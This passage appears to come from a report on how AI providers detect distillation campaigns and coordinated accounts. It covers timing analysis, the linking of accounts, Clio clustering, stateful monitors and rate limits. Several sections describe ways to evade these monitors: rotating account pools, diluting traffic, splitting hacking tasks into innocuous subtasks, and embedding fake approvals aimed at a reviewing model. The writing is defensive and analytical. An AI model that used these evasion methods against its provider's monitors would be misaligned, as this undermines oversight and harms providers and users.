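If eight workers (copies of a program) share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending another request, no more than eight accounts can be busy at once. When one account stops, another soon starts, so the number of active accounts stays unusually steady. SynchroTrap looks for accounts that act together, so it may miss accounts that take turns like this.

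Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the individual accounts' variances. The result is about 1 for unrelated accounts, because their ups and downs don't cancel out. It is about 0.2 if each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random.

The method's main use is finding the rest of a campaign after another alarm has identified some of its accounts. The software gives every other account three scores, one for being busy when the known accounts are idle, one for starting a request just after a known account finishes one, and one for being busy at the same time as the known accounts. It chooses among the scores by hiding each known account in turn and checking which score finds it best.

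In a live test with 742 accounts, Khilar gave the software 20% of each pool and 20 minutes of data. The AUC was 0.92 to 1.00 for four kinds of dispatcher (0.5 is guessing), but only 0.64 to 0.81 for several others. In an earlier run, when AI agents paused to use tools, the software did no better than guessing.

The software most reliably detected a pool of accounts belonging to a legitimate company, which Khilar had included for comparison. The company spread one queue of jobs over ten accounts, and the software detected the pool with an AUC of 1.00. Khilar writes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, "not why". A provider that banned every pool with this pattern would be especially likely to ban well-organised business customers.

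Khilar also tested the method on three hours of real traffic from Chutes, an AI hosting service. The software correctly classified 10 of 11 artificial pools and found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays. It left at least 96% of random groups unflagged, but even a 4% false-alarm rate would produce 40 false alarms for every 1,000 groups tested.

The software missed the rotating pools in this traffic when it had no known accounts to start from. Timing therefore works best as a second step, after another method has found some of the accounts. Content monitoring can do this, although Khilar (2026) found in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that the groups content monitoring flagged contained only 12–31% of a campaign's accounts.

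A provider can also test a suspected link by randomly delaying the end of some answers by a fraction of a second. If requests from another account arrive late after the delayed answers but not after the others, the same software probably controls both accounts. Because the provider chose the delays itself, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such a result. When Khilar delayed answers for every user, the average added delay was 76 milliseconds, but the paper recommends testing only accounts already under suspicion.

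None of these tests can find every campaign. Random delays by the client weaken the experiment, and some campaigns produce the same timing records as a set of independent honest customers. No statistical test of those records could tell the two apart, so the provider would need another kind of evidence.

### Combining the evidence

This example uses invented numbers to show how several signals combine. Suppose a provider is checking whether two accounts share an operator. Most pairs of accounts don't, so it starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 that they do. It then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal, as in the earlier calculation for two monitors in a row. A ratio of 5,000 for a shared card means that accounts with the same operator share a card 5,000 times as often as unrelated accounts do.

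| Evidence so far | Multiplier for the new signal | Odds of a shared operator | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Shared card | 5,000 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| Card and matching timing | 50 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Card, timing and shared proxy | 4 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Even if two accounts share a card, the probability that one operator runs both is below 5%, because unrelated pairs are so much more common. Without the card, the timing and the proxy multiply the odds by only 200, which gives odds of 1 to 500, or a probability of about 0.2%. The probability is slightly lower if the provider knows that the cards are different. An operator who pays for every account with a new virtual card therefore removes most of the evidence in this example.

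As with the two monitors, the multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent. Timing and proxy use can easily fail this condition, because a proxy service may send all its customers' requests through one program, which gives unrelated customers similar timing.

Suppose that, among accounts on the same proxy, unrelated pairs match in timing as often as pairs with a common operator. The timing then adds no evidence once the provider knows about the proxy, so the multiplier for both together is 4 instead of 200. The odds fall from 10:1 to 1:5 and the probability from 91% to 17%, so the provider should no longer believe that the accounts are linked.

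Khilar encountered a similar problem with the provider's equipment. When a server is busy, all its answers slow down, so every account looks slightly correlated with every other. The software has to remove this shared variation before looking for links between particular accounts. A provider that skipped this step would find the most false signs of coordination at its busiest times.

One remedy is to measure combinations of signals directly. The provider can take pairs of accounts that investigators have confirmed as linked or unrelated, and count how often a shared proxy and matching timing occur together in each group. These counts are biased, because the confirmed links come from operators careless enough to get caught. Operators who haven't been caught probably use the same payment card across accounts less often.

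### When a provider links the wrong accounts

A wrong merge puts unrelated people in one cluster. Proxy services are an obvious cause, since customers of the same service may not know each other. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Anthropic's September report. This shared infrastructure doesn't show that the three companies planned anything together. Attributing every request in the pools to Alibaba would also have overstated the size of Alibaba's campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the companies' traffic in its totals.

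When a proxy service resells access to a model, the service operates the accounts but its customers write the requests. A shared payment card, proxy and dispatcher may therefore be excellent evidence of who runs the accounts without showing who wanted a particular answer. A provider can reasonably ban the service for reselling access without permission, but it needs separate evidence before accusing a customer of copying a model or planning an attack.

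Some clustering methods can make a few wrong links much more harmful. SynchroTrap's clustering joins two groups as soon as a single pair of accounts connects them, so a chain of 100 accounts can depend on 99 separate links. If a provider links two accounts whenever the odds that they share an operator reach 10 to 1, about one link in 11 is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 99 links are right is then about 1 in 12,500. Requiring odds of 1,000 to 1 raises that chance to 91%.

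A cluster in which most accounts connect to many others is much safer to attribute to one operator than a long chain, where a single false link can join two unrelated groups. Investigators can test a suspicious cluster by removing the link that joins its two halves and checking whether any other evidence connects them.

Resources shared by many people can also create false links. Facebook had a few IP addresses with more than 100,000 daily users each. A match on one of these is almost no evidence of a common operator, while a match on an address that only two accounts have ever used could be strong evidence. The provider should adjust the multiplier for the number of people who share the resource, whether it is an IP address, an email domain or a piece of software.

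Linked accounts can also belong to victims. Facebook's security team examined how attackers had obtained some of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught installing malicious apps. Only about 29% were fake. Attackers had taken over about 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners. The clusters correctly identified accounts under common control, but most of those accounts had innocent owners.

Facebook limited the damage by asking members of large clusters to pass a test, such as a CAPTCHA, instead of banning them all. It also cancelled only actions that matched one by every other account in the cluster, which preserved most of the owners' normal activity. But Facebook caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts twice, some of them after attackers had passed the tests.

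How certain a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Odds of 10 to 1 are good enough to send two accounts to the same reviewer, who loses a few minutes if the link is wrong. If the provider banned 1,100 accounts at those odds, about 100 of them would have no connection to the operator. Recording the reason for each link would help a reviewer who hears an appeal see whether the ban rests on a payment card or on a university's Wi-Fi.

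### Gaps in what a provider can see

Zero data retention removes the content of requests but not necessarily the billing and timing records. Linking accounts may therefore be one of the few methods still available, but the results are harder to interpret because the provider has no earlier requests to check. If it finds a group of accounts with a common dispatcher, it may be unable to tell a campaign from a company with several accounts. In its September report, Anthropic called data retention a necessary part of safe access to advanced biology capabilities, after researchers at state-linked institutions had used zero-retention arrangements to avoid scrutiny.

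Sales through cloud companies also make accounts harder to link. Anthropic said in its February disclosure that proxy services spread their traffic across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. When a customer buys access through a cloud company, that company may hold the payment and registration details while the AI provider sees only the requests. In that case, neither company can make the calculation in the table above by itself. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI labs, but doesn't say what they send back.

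When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the provider has complete card and registration details, but they belong to the victim. The account may also have years of honest use behind it. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To detect this, a provider has to compare the account's activity with its own past and look for a sudden change in addresses, software or working hours. If the provider then links the account to others, it should treat the period after the theft separately, or the victim will appear to be part of the group.

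### The privacy case against wider linking

Some customers keep separate accounts for privacy, and linking undoes that separation. An employee may keep medical questions out of a work account, and a journalist may use a second account to protect a source. Neither breaks a rule by doing so, but software that compares cards, addresses and working hours across all customers would connect their accounts too. Anthropic has traced traffic to named researchers, which shows how much such records can reveal. The same techniques would work on a dissident, and a government could demand the results.

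Investigations also expose the data of people who never dealt with the provider. Traffic that the Chinese companies forwarded to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of end users. Many had used an outside service that routes requests between models, and probably did not know that Anthropic would receive their messages. Keeping this traffic longer would preserve their data as well as the evidence against the companies.

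Defenders of linking can reply that the provider already keeps payment and connection records to run its business, and that comparing them is less intrusive than having staff read conversations. Anthropic adds that content alone isn't always enough to decide a case. In toxin research, for example, the same request may help develop a new painkiller or a weapon, so the provider needs to know something about the account and the institution behind it.

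Metadata can reveal content, which weakens the first part of this reply. Khilar cites research in which eavesdroppers inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with AI models from the timing and length of the text. This usually doesn't matter to the provider, which can see the conversation anyway. But for a customer with zero data retention, detailed timing records could preserve a little of what the provider promised not to keep.

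A provider can avoid much of the objection by waiting until a reliable alarm has identified some accounts, searching only for others connected to them, and deleting the comparisons that find no connection. It can also compare scrambled versions of card numbers, so that analysts see a match without seeing the card. In Khilar's test on real traffic, this less intrusive search worked, while the blind search for rotating pools failed. But it can't find an operator who never sets off an alarm. To catch those operators, a provider has to compare everyone, and so far there is little public evidence that doing so would find them.

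## Finding one campaign in the content of many accounts

When cards, network addresses and timing fail to connect a campaign's accounts, the provider can still examine their requests. The data-analyst prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure was harmless on its own, and the campaign became visible only because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. If 500 accounts sent 50,000 variations, each sent 100 on average, and an honest analyst with a script might send that many in an afternoon.

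Anthropic looks for a large volume of requests on a few subjects, a repetitive structure, and content that would be valuable for training a model. A sudden shift in traffic can also reveal a campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest customers also rush to try new models, so a provider would need to check whether the accounts that switched had already been sending similar requests.

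A campaign is easy to find when its accounts repeat the same text, because software can match identical text with very little computation. Khilar notes in the paper on content monitoring that Alibaba's fixed instruction was enough to link its accounts. Reworded prompts are harder to find because the software has to compare meanings. An attack split into subtasks is harder still, because the subtasks may have little wording or subject matter in common.

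### Clustering conversations after the fact

Anthropic had a tool for finding such patterns more than a year before that disclosure. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details. The system then turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It groups the vectors using k-means, a standard clustering method. A language model gives each cluster a title and a short description, and analysts browse these instead of reading conversations.

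In late September 2024, Anthropic's Clio system detected a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post announcing the system, the pattern across accounts broke the company's rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio has also helped Anthropic find people reselling access to Claude without permission.

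A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 10 million would cost about $4,900. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result is good evidence that the clusters reflect what people talk about, but it doesn't measure how many campaigns Clio would find.

Clio's privacy rules also limit what it can detect. It discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, because their descriptions might reveal something about an individual. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A spam network easily exceeds that, but a small team working on one intrusion might not. Tamkin and colleagues' published usage figures exclude business and API customers, and the spam network used the free version of Claude,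 so neither shows how well Clio would work on distillation through the API.

Anthropic did not let Clio ban anyone automatically. Staff reviewed worrying clusters and then, under strict access rules, the individual accounts. Clio and the company's existing classifiers rated broadly the same clusters as worrying, with a correlation of 0.71. Some of the differences were due to errors by the classifiers, which had missed harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged job-seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés. A provider looking for the job-application fraud described earlier would have to avoid flagging such job-seekers. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

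### Clustering requests as they arrive

Clio's analysts learn about a campaign after Claude has answered its requests. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues presented a stateful monitor that tries to stop a distributed attack while it is still under way. It handles each request as follows:

1. A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
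2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector.
3. The monitor adds the request to the cluster with the most similar centre, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious entries, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by score.
5. If the new request has a high score, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious entries from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

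The rule in step 3 uses the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. Let *e* be the vector of the new request and *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₘ the centres of the existing clusters. The monitor finds the cluster *j* for which *e* · *c*ⱼ is largest. If that value is at least a threshold τ, the monitor adds the request to cluster *j*, which shifts the cluster's centre slightly. Otherwise the request becomes the centre of a new cluster.

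The following invented example applies the rule to four requests from four accounts. It sets τ to 0.85 and uses vectors of two numbers each, whereas real ones have hundreds or more.

| Account | Request | Vector | Best match | Suspicion score | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | Write a work history for a programming job | (1.00, 0.00) | none | 0.35 | Starts cluster 1 |
| B | Convert a recipe to metric units | (0.10, −0.99) | 0.10 | 0.01 | Starts cluster 2 |
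| C | Write a different work history for the same job | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.92 | 0.45 | Joins cluster 1 |
| D | Make that employer's laptop appear to be in another country | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.89 | 0.55 | Joins cluster 1 and triggers a review |

Request D would not have matched request A alone, because their inner product is only 0.80. But adding request C had moved the cluster's centre to (0.96, 0.195), the average of A and C, and D is close enough to that centre to match.

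Suppose any request scoring above 0.7 goes straight to the second review. None of these requests scores that high. Brown and colleagues let several moderate scores trigger a review if enough earlier entries exceed a minimum score and the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold. Suppose two earlier entries must score above 0.3, and the two highest scores must total more than 0.9. When C arrives, only one earlier entry qualifies. When D arrives, A and C both qualify and the two highest scores add up to 1.00, so the language model reads all three requests together.

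The work for each request grows as O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*. The first term is for computing the ordinary suspicion score. The second is for comparing the request with the centres of all *M* clusters, which takes work proportional to *dM*, where *d* is the length of a vector, and for sorting the results, which takes work proportional to *M* log *M*. In the third, *C* is the work a second review takes, and *q* is 1 if the request needs one and 0 if it doesn't.

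Comparing each request with clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with all earlier traffic. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, 5,000 clusters and a million stored conversations, the monitor needs about 5 million multiplications to compare a request with every cluster. Comparing it with every stored conversation would take a billion, and rebuilding all the clusters from scratch, as Clio does in each run, would take far more.

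### How well it worked

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks that could solve hacking exercises. A weak open model planned each attack and gave copies of GPT-5.2 subtasks disguised as ordinary engineering, without revealing the overall aim. On ten hard exercises, the weak model solved none by itself and about 37% with this help.

The researchers hid the conversations from 50 attacks among recordings of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test with five different samples of these recordings. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. The standard monitor scored one conversation at a time.

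| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge, so the improvement came from showing it evidence from other accounts. The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the stateful monitor caught the same share of attacks with fewer than half as many wrongly refused conversations.

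The standard monitor did better here than in the comparison described at the start, where it caught about 20% of distributed attacks. This is probably because an attack spread over many conversations gives a monitor many chances to catch it, and a single refusal counts as catching it.

With 50 attacks, the difference between 65.8% and 55% is about five attacks. Changing the background five times shows that the result doesn't depend on one sample of benign traffic, but it adds no new attacks. The direction of the effect is believable because it appears at every setting, but its size is less certain.

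Brown and colleagues also measured how many steps an attacker completed before a refusal. At 100 to 1, the 99th percentile was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor at its more sensitive setting, and 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. They base their claim of about 30% earlier detection on this difference. But they counted a missed attack as lasting its full length, and the stateful monitor missed 15% of attacks at this setting, so the slowest 1% must consist largely of attacks it never caught. The improvement shows that fewer long attacks ran to the end, which is valuable, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the monitor catches a typical attack.

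About 99% of requests took nearly the same time as under the standard monitor, because they needed only a score and a comparison with the cluster centres. The rest had to wait for the second review. Storage grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then tried to defeat successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which an outside attacker normally can't, and could clear the monitor's memory. All six had co-written the paper, so the test was demanding but not independent.

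In an earlier version, changes in surface wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, none of which held enough evidence. The final version therefore looks at a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous entries could also stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

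Some attackers included fake approvals in their requests, addressed to the reviewing model. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) and missed it in the other 116. This is another reason to limit which cases a language model may close on its own.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People who develop a jailbreak try many variants and often change accounts between attempts, so the failed variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, whereas within a single conversation the rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens. Help against jailbreaks may be the most practical benefit for a provider, because repeated attempts are probably easier to recognise than carefully disguised subtasks.

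### From the test to a real service

A false-positive rate of 1.47% on 10 million benign conversations means 147,000 wrong refusals. If the provider sent these conversations to people instead of refusing them, it would need about 1,500 reviewers under the earlier assumption of five minutes per case.

Real traffic also has far more than 100 benign conversations for each attack. The earlier staffing example had 100 harmful conversations among 10 million, or about 100,000 to 1. At the same false-positive rate, wrong refusals per attack conversation would rise from 1.5 to about 1,500.

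The rate might not stay the same, because clusters also collect suspicious entries from honest users. Suppose 0.1% of honest requests about résumés have a suspicion score above 0.3. A cluster of 1,000 such requests would contain, on average, one of these, and a cluster of a million would contain 1,000. Two were enough to trigger a second review in the invented example, so every new request in the larger cluster could trigger one, and users would lose the speed advantage as well. A provider could delete old entries or raise the threshold as a cluster grows, but either would make slow campaigns harder to catch. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows when the benign background is very large.

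Filtering the traffic first would help if the filter kept the attacks. A filter that removed 99.9% of benign conversations would cut the ratio of benign conversations to attacks from 100,000:1 to 100:1, and wrongly refusing 1.47% of the remaining 10,000 benign conversations would produce only 147 wrong refusals. But a filter based on suspicion would tend to remove diluted subtasks, which are designed to look harmless. Filtering by subject is safer. For example, a provider could run the monitor only on sessions in which an agent examines software for weaknesses. The remaining benign users would be mostly security professionals, and the monitor would probably make more mistakes about them than about ordinary programmers.

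The tests may understate that problem. Brown and colleagues told their monitors to treat hacking exercises as forbidden, although students and professionals do them every day. The researchers also warned the reviewing model that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

An operator could also overload the second review with many moderately suspicious requests, which would slow the service for honest users in the same clusters. The monitor could limit the damage by judging each cluster once and reusing the result for a short time, but a single wrong decision could then affect many people.

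### Honest users who act alike

Khilar argues that how much of a distillation campaign a provider could find from content alone depends mainly on what honest users send. Students with the same homework send similar questions, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive of these honest groups.

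Khilar's monitor summarises the subjects each account asked about during a week and compares them with those from the previous four weeks. It then looks for accounts whose interests have shifted in the same direction. The most robust version ignores how far each account has shifted, because padding an account with ordinary requests makes the shift smaller without changing its direction.

Khilar tested the monitor on records of real ChatGPT conversations, with 50 simulated campaign accounts mixed in. After finalizing the design, Khilar ran it on 17 weeks of records that had not been used to develop it.

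| Campaign | Weeks in which the most robust version caught it |
|---|---:|
| Questions from a public maths dataset | 100% |
| The same, with half the requests replaced by ordinary ones | 50–96% |
| Real users' requests, chosen to favour useful subjects | 3–4% |

False alarms occurred in at most about 2% of weeks, or roughly one week a year. This rate is not comparable with Brown and colleagues' 1.47%, which is a share of conversations. Khilar's monitor raises at most one alarm a week and flags a group of accounts for people to examine. That makes it much easier to staff, but far too slow to interrupt an attack.

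The simulated accounts also made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts in the main tests, at 14–50%. A campaign of 50 accounts would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts, and even the 3,500 that Alibaba used at its peak would be 0.35% of a service with a million. When the simulated accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low.

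An alarm doesn't prove that anyone is copying a model. During development, honest groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts triggered an earlier version of the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. A provider that banned every flagged group would ban customers comparing models before buying one.

A campaign can also become part of the monitor's baseline for normal activity. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the baseline, the most robust version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and two other versions' rates fell almost to zero. Khilar recommends keeping older, fixed copies of the baseline next to the current one so that gradual changes remain visible.

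Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and measured how much it improved at maths. The campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. This suggests that dilution can make distillation less worthwhile, although the result comes from one very small model and one test.

Companies that forward their own customers' requests avoid this drawback, because their customers keep supplying genuine requests. One such relay sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. If its traffic has the same statistical pattern as ordinary users' traffic, no monitor that sees only content can tell them apart. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and one that mixed several people's conversations in the same account might still leave traces.

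Content monitoring works better when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96–100% of them, though with thresholds that a provider could not know in advance. In a flagged group, 94–100% of the accounts belonged to the campaign, so the group is a reliable starting point for the timing search described earlier.

### Rival designs and an outside test

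*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does without the second review and uses no account data. It has two embedding models. The first compares the literal meaning of requests, so that a near copy of an earlier request gets the same decision. The researchers trained the second on fragments of harmful tasks, so that it gives fragments of the same task similar vectors even when they have few words in common. If a request is new but the second model gives it a vector close to that of an earlier request, TwinGate blocks it.

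On its own dataset of 3.6 million requests, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of about 77% of harmful tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. The first block came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. At a rate of 0.2%, TwinGate would still wrongly refuse 20,000 out of 10 million benign requests.

*Magnet* (2026) proposes keeping a list of what an attacker has obtained. A language model reads the answers from each session and records which components of known attacks they supplied. The system then adds up the components across sessions. A reviewer can easily check a flag that lists the collected components. But the system keeps a separate total for each attacker, so the provider must first work out which sessions came from the same attacker.

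Sun and colleagues' August 2026 study of unlinkable identities includes the closest thing to an outside replication of Brown and colleagues' monitor. They adapted its design and held it to the study's limits on wrong refusals, 1% for honest requests that matched an attacker's and 0.5% for other traffic. At the setting they chose in advance, the adapted monitor blocked nothing, and every attack succeeded.

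This was a loose copy of the original. The reviewing model was much smaller, with 2 billion parameters, and saw only the first 400 characters of each request and of up to four earlier ones. The limits were also stricter than any setting Brown and colleagues reported, the lowest of which refused 1.47% of benign conversations. The result suggests that the design needs a capable reviewing model and enough text, but it does not refute the original findings.

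The choice of honest requests matters more. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary coding and chat, while Sun and colleagues also included honest people who asked for exactly what the attacker needed. The adapted monitor's scores separated relevant requests from ordinary traffic very well (AUC 0.97), but were no better than guessing at separating attackers from honest people who wanted the same code (AUC 0.50). The weak reviewing model gave nearly every request in this second comparison the same score, so a better model might separate them somewhat better.

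The defence with an exact list of the pieces understood each request perfectly, and it stopped every attack when it added up requests across all users. But it also blocked 22% of the honest requests for those pieces, because it treated unrelated users as one team. Content can show that all the pieces of an attack have been requested, but the provider needs other evidence to know whether one operator received them.

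The same study, which shares its lead author with TwinGate, found that TwinGate also blocked nothing under the same limits. When the researchers enforced only the limit on matching requests, TwinGate blocked 43–63% of ordinary traffic, compared with fewer than 0.2% of benign requests in its own test. A false-positive rate measured on a researcher's dataset can therefore be more than 200 times too low for other traffic. Before relying on a published rate, a provider should test any such monitor on its own traffic, without letting it block anyone.

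### What Anthropic reports about its own system

Khilar's study of timing cites figures that Anthropic published in October 2026 on its defences against distillation. Anthropic's classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of an account first joining a campaign, and the company puts their false-positive rate at under 0.1%. Anthropic had said in February that it also had tools to identify coordinated activity across many accounts, but it has not explained how they work.

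A single account produces little evidence in two hours. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba's accounts each sent very roughly 850 requests a day, or about 70 in two hours. If such an account used a fixed prompt, the classifiers could detect it after a few requests. If the wording varied, they would probably need to recognise the type of request from earlier campaigns or combine evidence from several accounts.

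The false-positive figure is harder to interpret. If it is the share of honest accounts that Anthropic wrongly bans, a service with a million honest accounts could wrongly ban up to 1,000. If it is the share of bans that are mistaken, 50,000 bans would include fewer than 50 mistakes. The speed figure also covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught. It doesn't show how long the others lasted, which would include any relay whose requests looked like everyone else's.

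## Setting rate limits and raising the cost of an account

Finding a campaign takes time, and the operator keeps collecting answers until the provider acts. A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period, which limits how much the operator can collect in the meantime. It doesn't depend on a classifier or reviewer recognising anything, so it works even when the review queue is full.

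### How a rate limit works

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for API customers, the company limits requests with a standard method called a token bucket. Each customer has an imaginary bucket of permits, which programmers call tokens, though they are unrelated to the word fragments that models read. Every request uses one permit, and the system adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses requests.

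Suppose a bucket holds 10 permits and gains one a minute. A customer who has been away all night can send 10 requests at once, but the system refuses the eleventh until a minute has passed. In the first hour the customer can send at most 10 + 60 = 70 requests, and in a full day 10 + 1,440 = 1,450. The bucket's size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits the total over longer periods.

Anthropic applies its limits to a whole organisation, so a customer can't raise them by creating more API keys. But an operator who controls 100 organisations has 100 separate limits, and in this example can send 145,000 requests a day without exceeding any of them. An operator's total limit is therefore the limit per account multiplied by the number of accounts they control.

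### The time and money an operator needs

An operator with *N* accounts, each limited to *L* requests a day, needs at least *Q* / (*N* × *L*) days to send *Q* requests. With a limit of 500 a day per account, a million requests take 2,000 days from one account and two days from 1,000 accounts.

If an account costs *a* and each request costs *p*, an operator sending *Q* requests from *N* accounts pays *N* × *a* + *Q* × *p*, provided the accounts last. If the provider bans each account after *s* requests on average, the operator needs *Q*/*s* accounts in total, and each request costs *a*/*s* + *p*. A $1 account adds a hundredth of a cent to each request if it lasts for 10,000 requests, and ten cents if it lasts for ten.

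An account that costs *a* and may send *L* requests a day can send at most *L* × *d* requests if it survives for *d* days, so it adds at least *a* / (*L* × *d*) to the cost of each request. The provider can raise this amount by making accounts more expensive, lowering the limit or banning accounts sooner, and the effects multiply. Suppose a $1 account may send 500 requests a day and lasts two hours. It can send about 42 requests, so it adds 2.4 cents to the cost of each. A $50 account would add $1.20.

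### Requests per account in the September cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report has enough data to calculate how heavily four of the distillation campaigns used their accounts. The last column gives the average number of exchanges per account per day.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
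| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

These averages don't show bursts or account rotation. If each of Moonshot's accounts was active on only one of the ten days, about 538 were in use each day and each sent about 56 requests, perhaps all within a few minutes. Zhipu's figure may also be too low. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days, and if the 273 accounts sent all of them, the average would be about 1,100 a day.

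The next table shows how many accounts each campaign would need to keep up its pace under three hypothetical daily limits, if it used every account up to the limit.

| Campaign | Accounts it had | Limit of 500 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | 3,500 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 154 | 385 | 7,706 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 40 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | 60 | 150 | 3,000 |

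A limit of 200 would slow Alibaba considerably and Zhipu a little, but it would not affect Xiaomi or Moonshot. Most people who type their own questions would never notice it, though developers who use coding agents might well exceed it and would need a way to ask for more. Even a limit of 10, which would make the service useless to many honest customers, would leave Moonshot with more accounts than it needs.

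Anthropic's published request limits are much looser. An organisation in the Start tier, the lowest with published limits, can send 1,000 requests a minute to the Opus 4 models that Alibaba targeted. That is 1.44 million a day, so two or three such accounts could have carried Alibaba's peak traffic if nothing else had restricted them.

The Start tier's spending cap of $500 a month probably would have restricted Alibaba's accounts. If an exchange cost ten cents, an account would reach the cap after 5,000 exchanges, or about six days at Alibaba's pace. A spending cap can therefore restrict a campaign that a limit per minute would not affect. It also limits the bill that the victim of a stolen API key could face, although the Scale tier's cap of $200,000 would still let a thief run up a very large one. Anthropic does not report which tiers Alibaba's accounts were in, and the limits may have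 been different last summer.

Tight limits also help detection. One way of assigning accounts to an operator's programs evades Khilar's timing analysis without reducing throughput when limits are loose. When limits were tight and the operator could run only a few programs at once, this assignment reduced throughput to 55–61% of normal.

### What accounts cost

Some account checks cost an operator very little to pass. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) describes a study of a year's prices from four sellers of throwaway phone numbers, which people use to pass text-message checks on many websites. A number typically cost less than 30 US cents. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial". At that price, numbers for 3,500 accounts would cost about $1,000.

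Resold access to Claude is also cheap. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, puts the usual price at 70–90% below Anthropic's own. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest reseller. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is $61, or less than two cents per dollar of credit. (Lenhard gives 13 cents, apparently by treating the yuan as dollars.)

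These discounts are a poor measure of what an account costs to obtain. Qian describes resellers who use free trial credit, divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers or quietly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which models sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. Some resellers may also sell their customers' conversations, though Qian could not verify how common this is. A reseller with that income could buy expensive accounts and still charge less than the provider.

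Accounts that have passed an identity check seem to cost much more than unverified ones. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, cites advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340). The price depended on the subscription plan, so part of it may be for the plan itself. The sellers offered no guarantee against a later ban by Anthropic.

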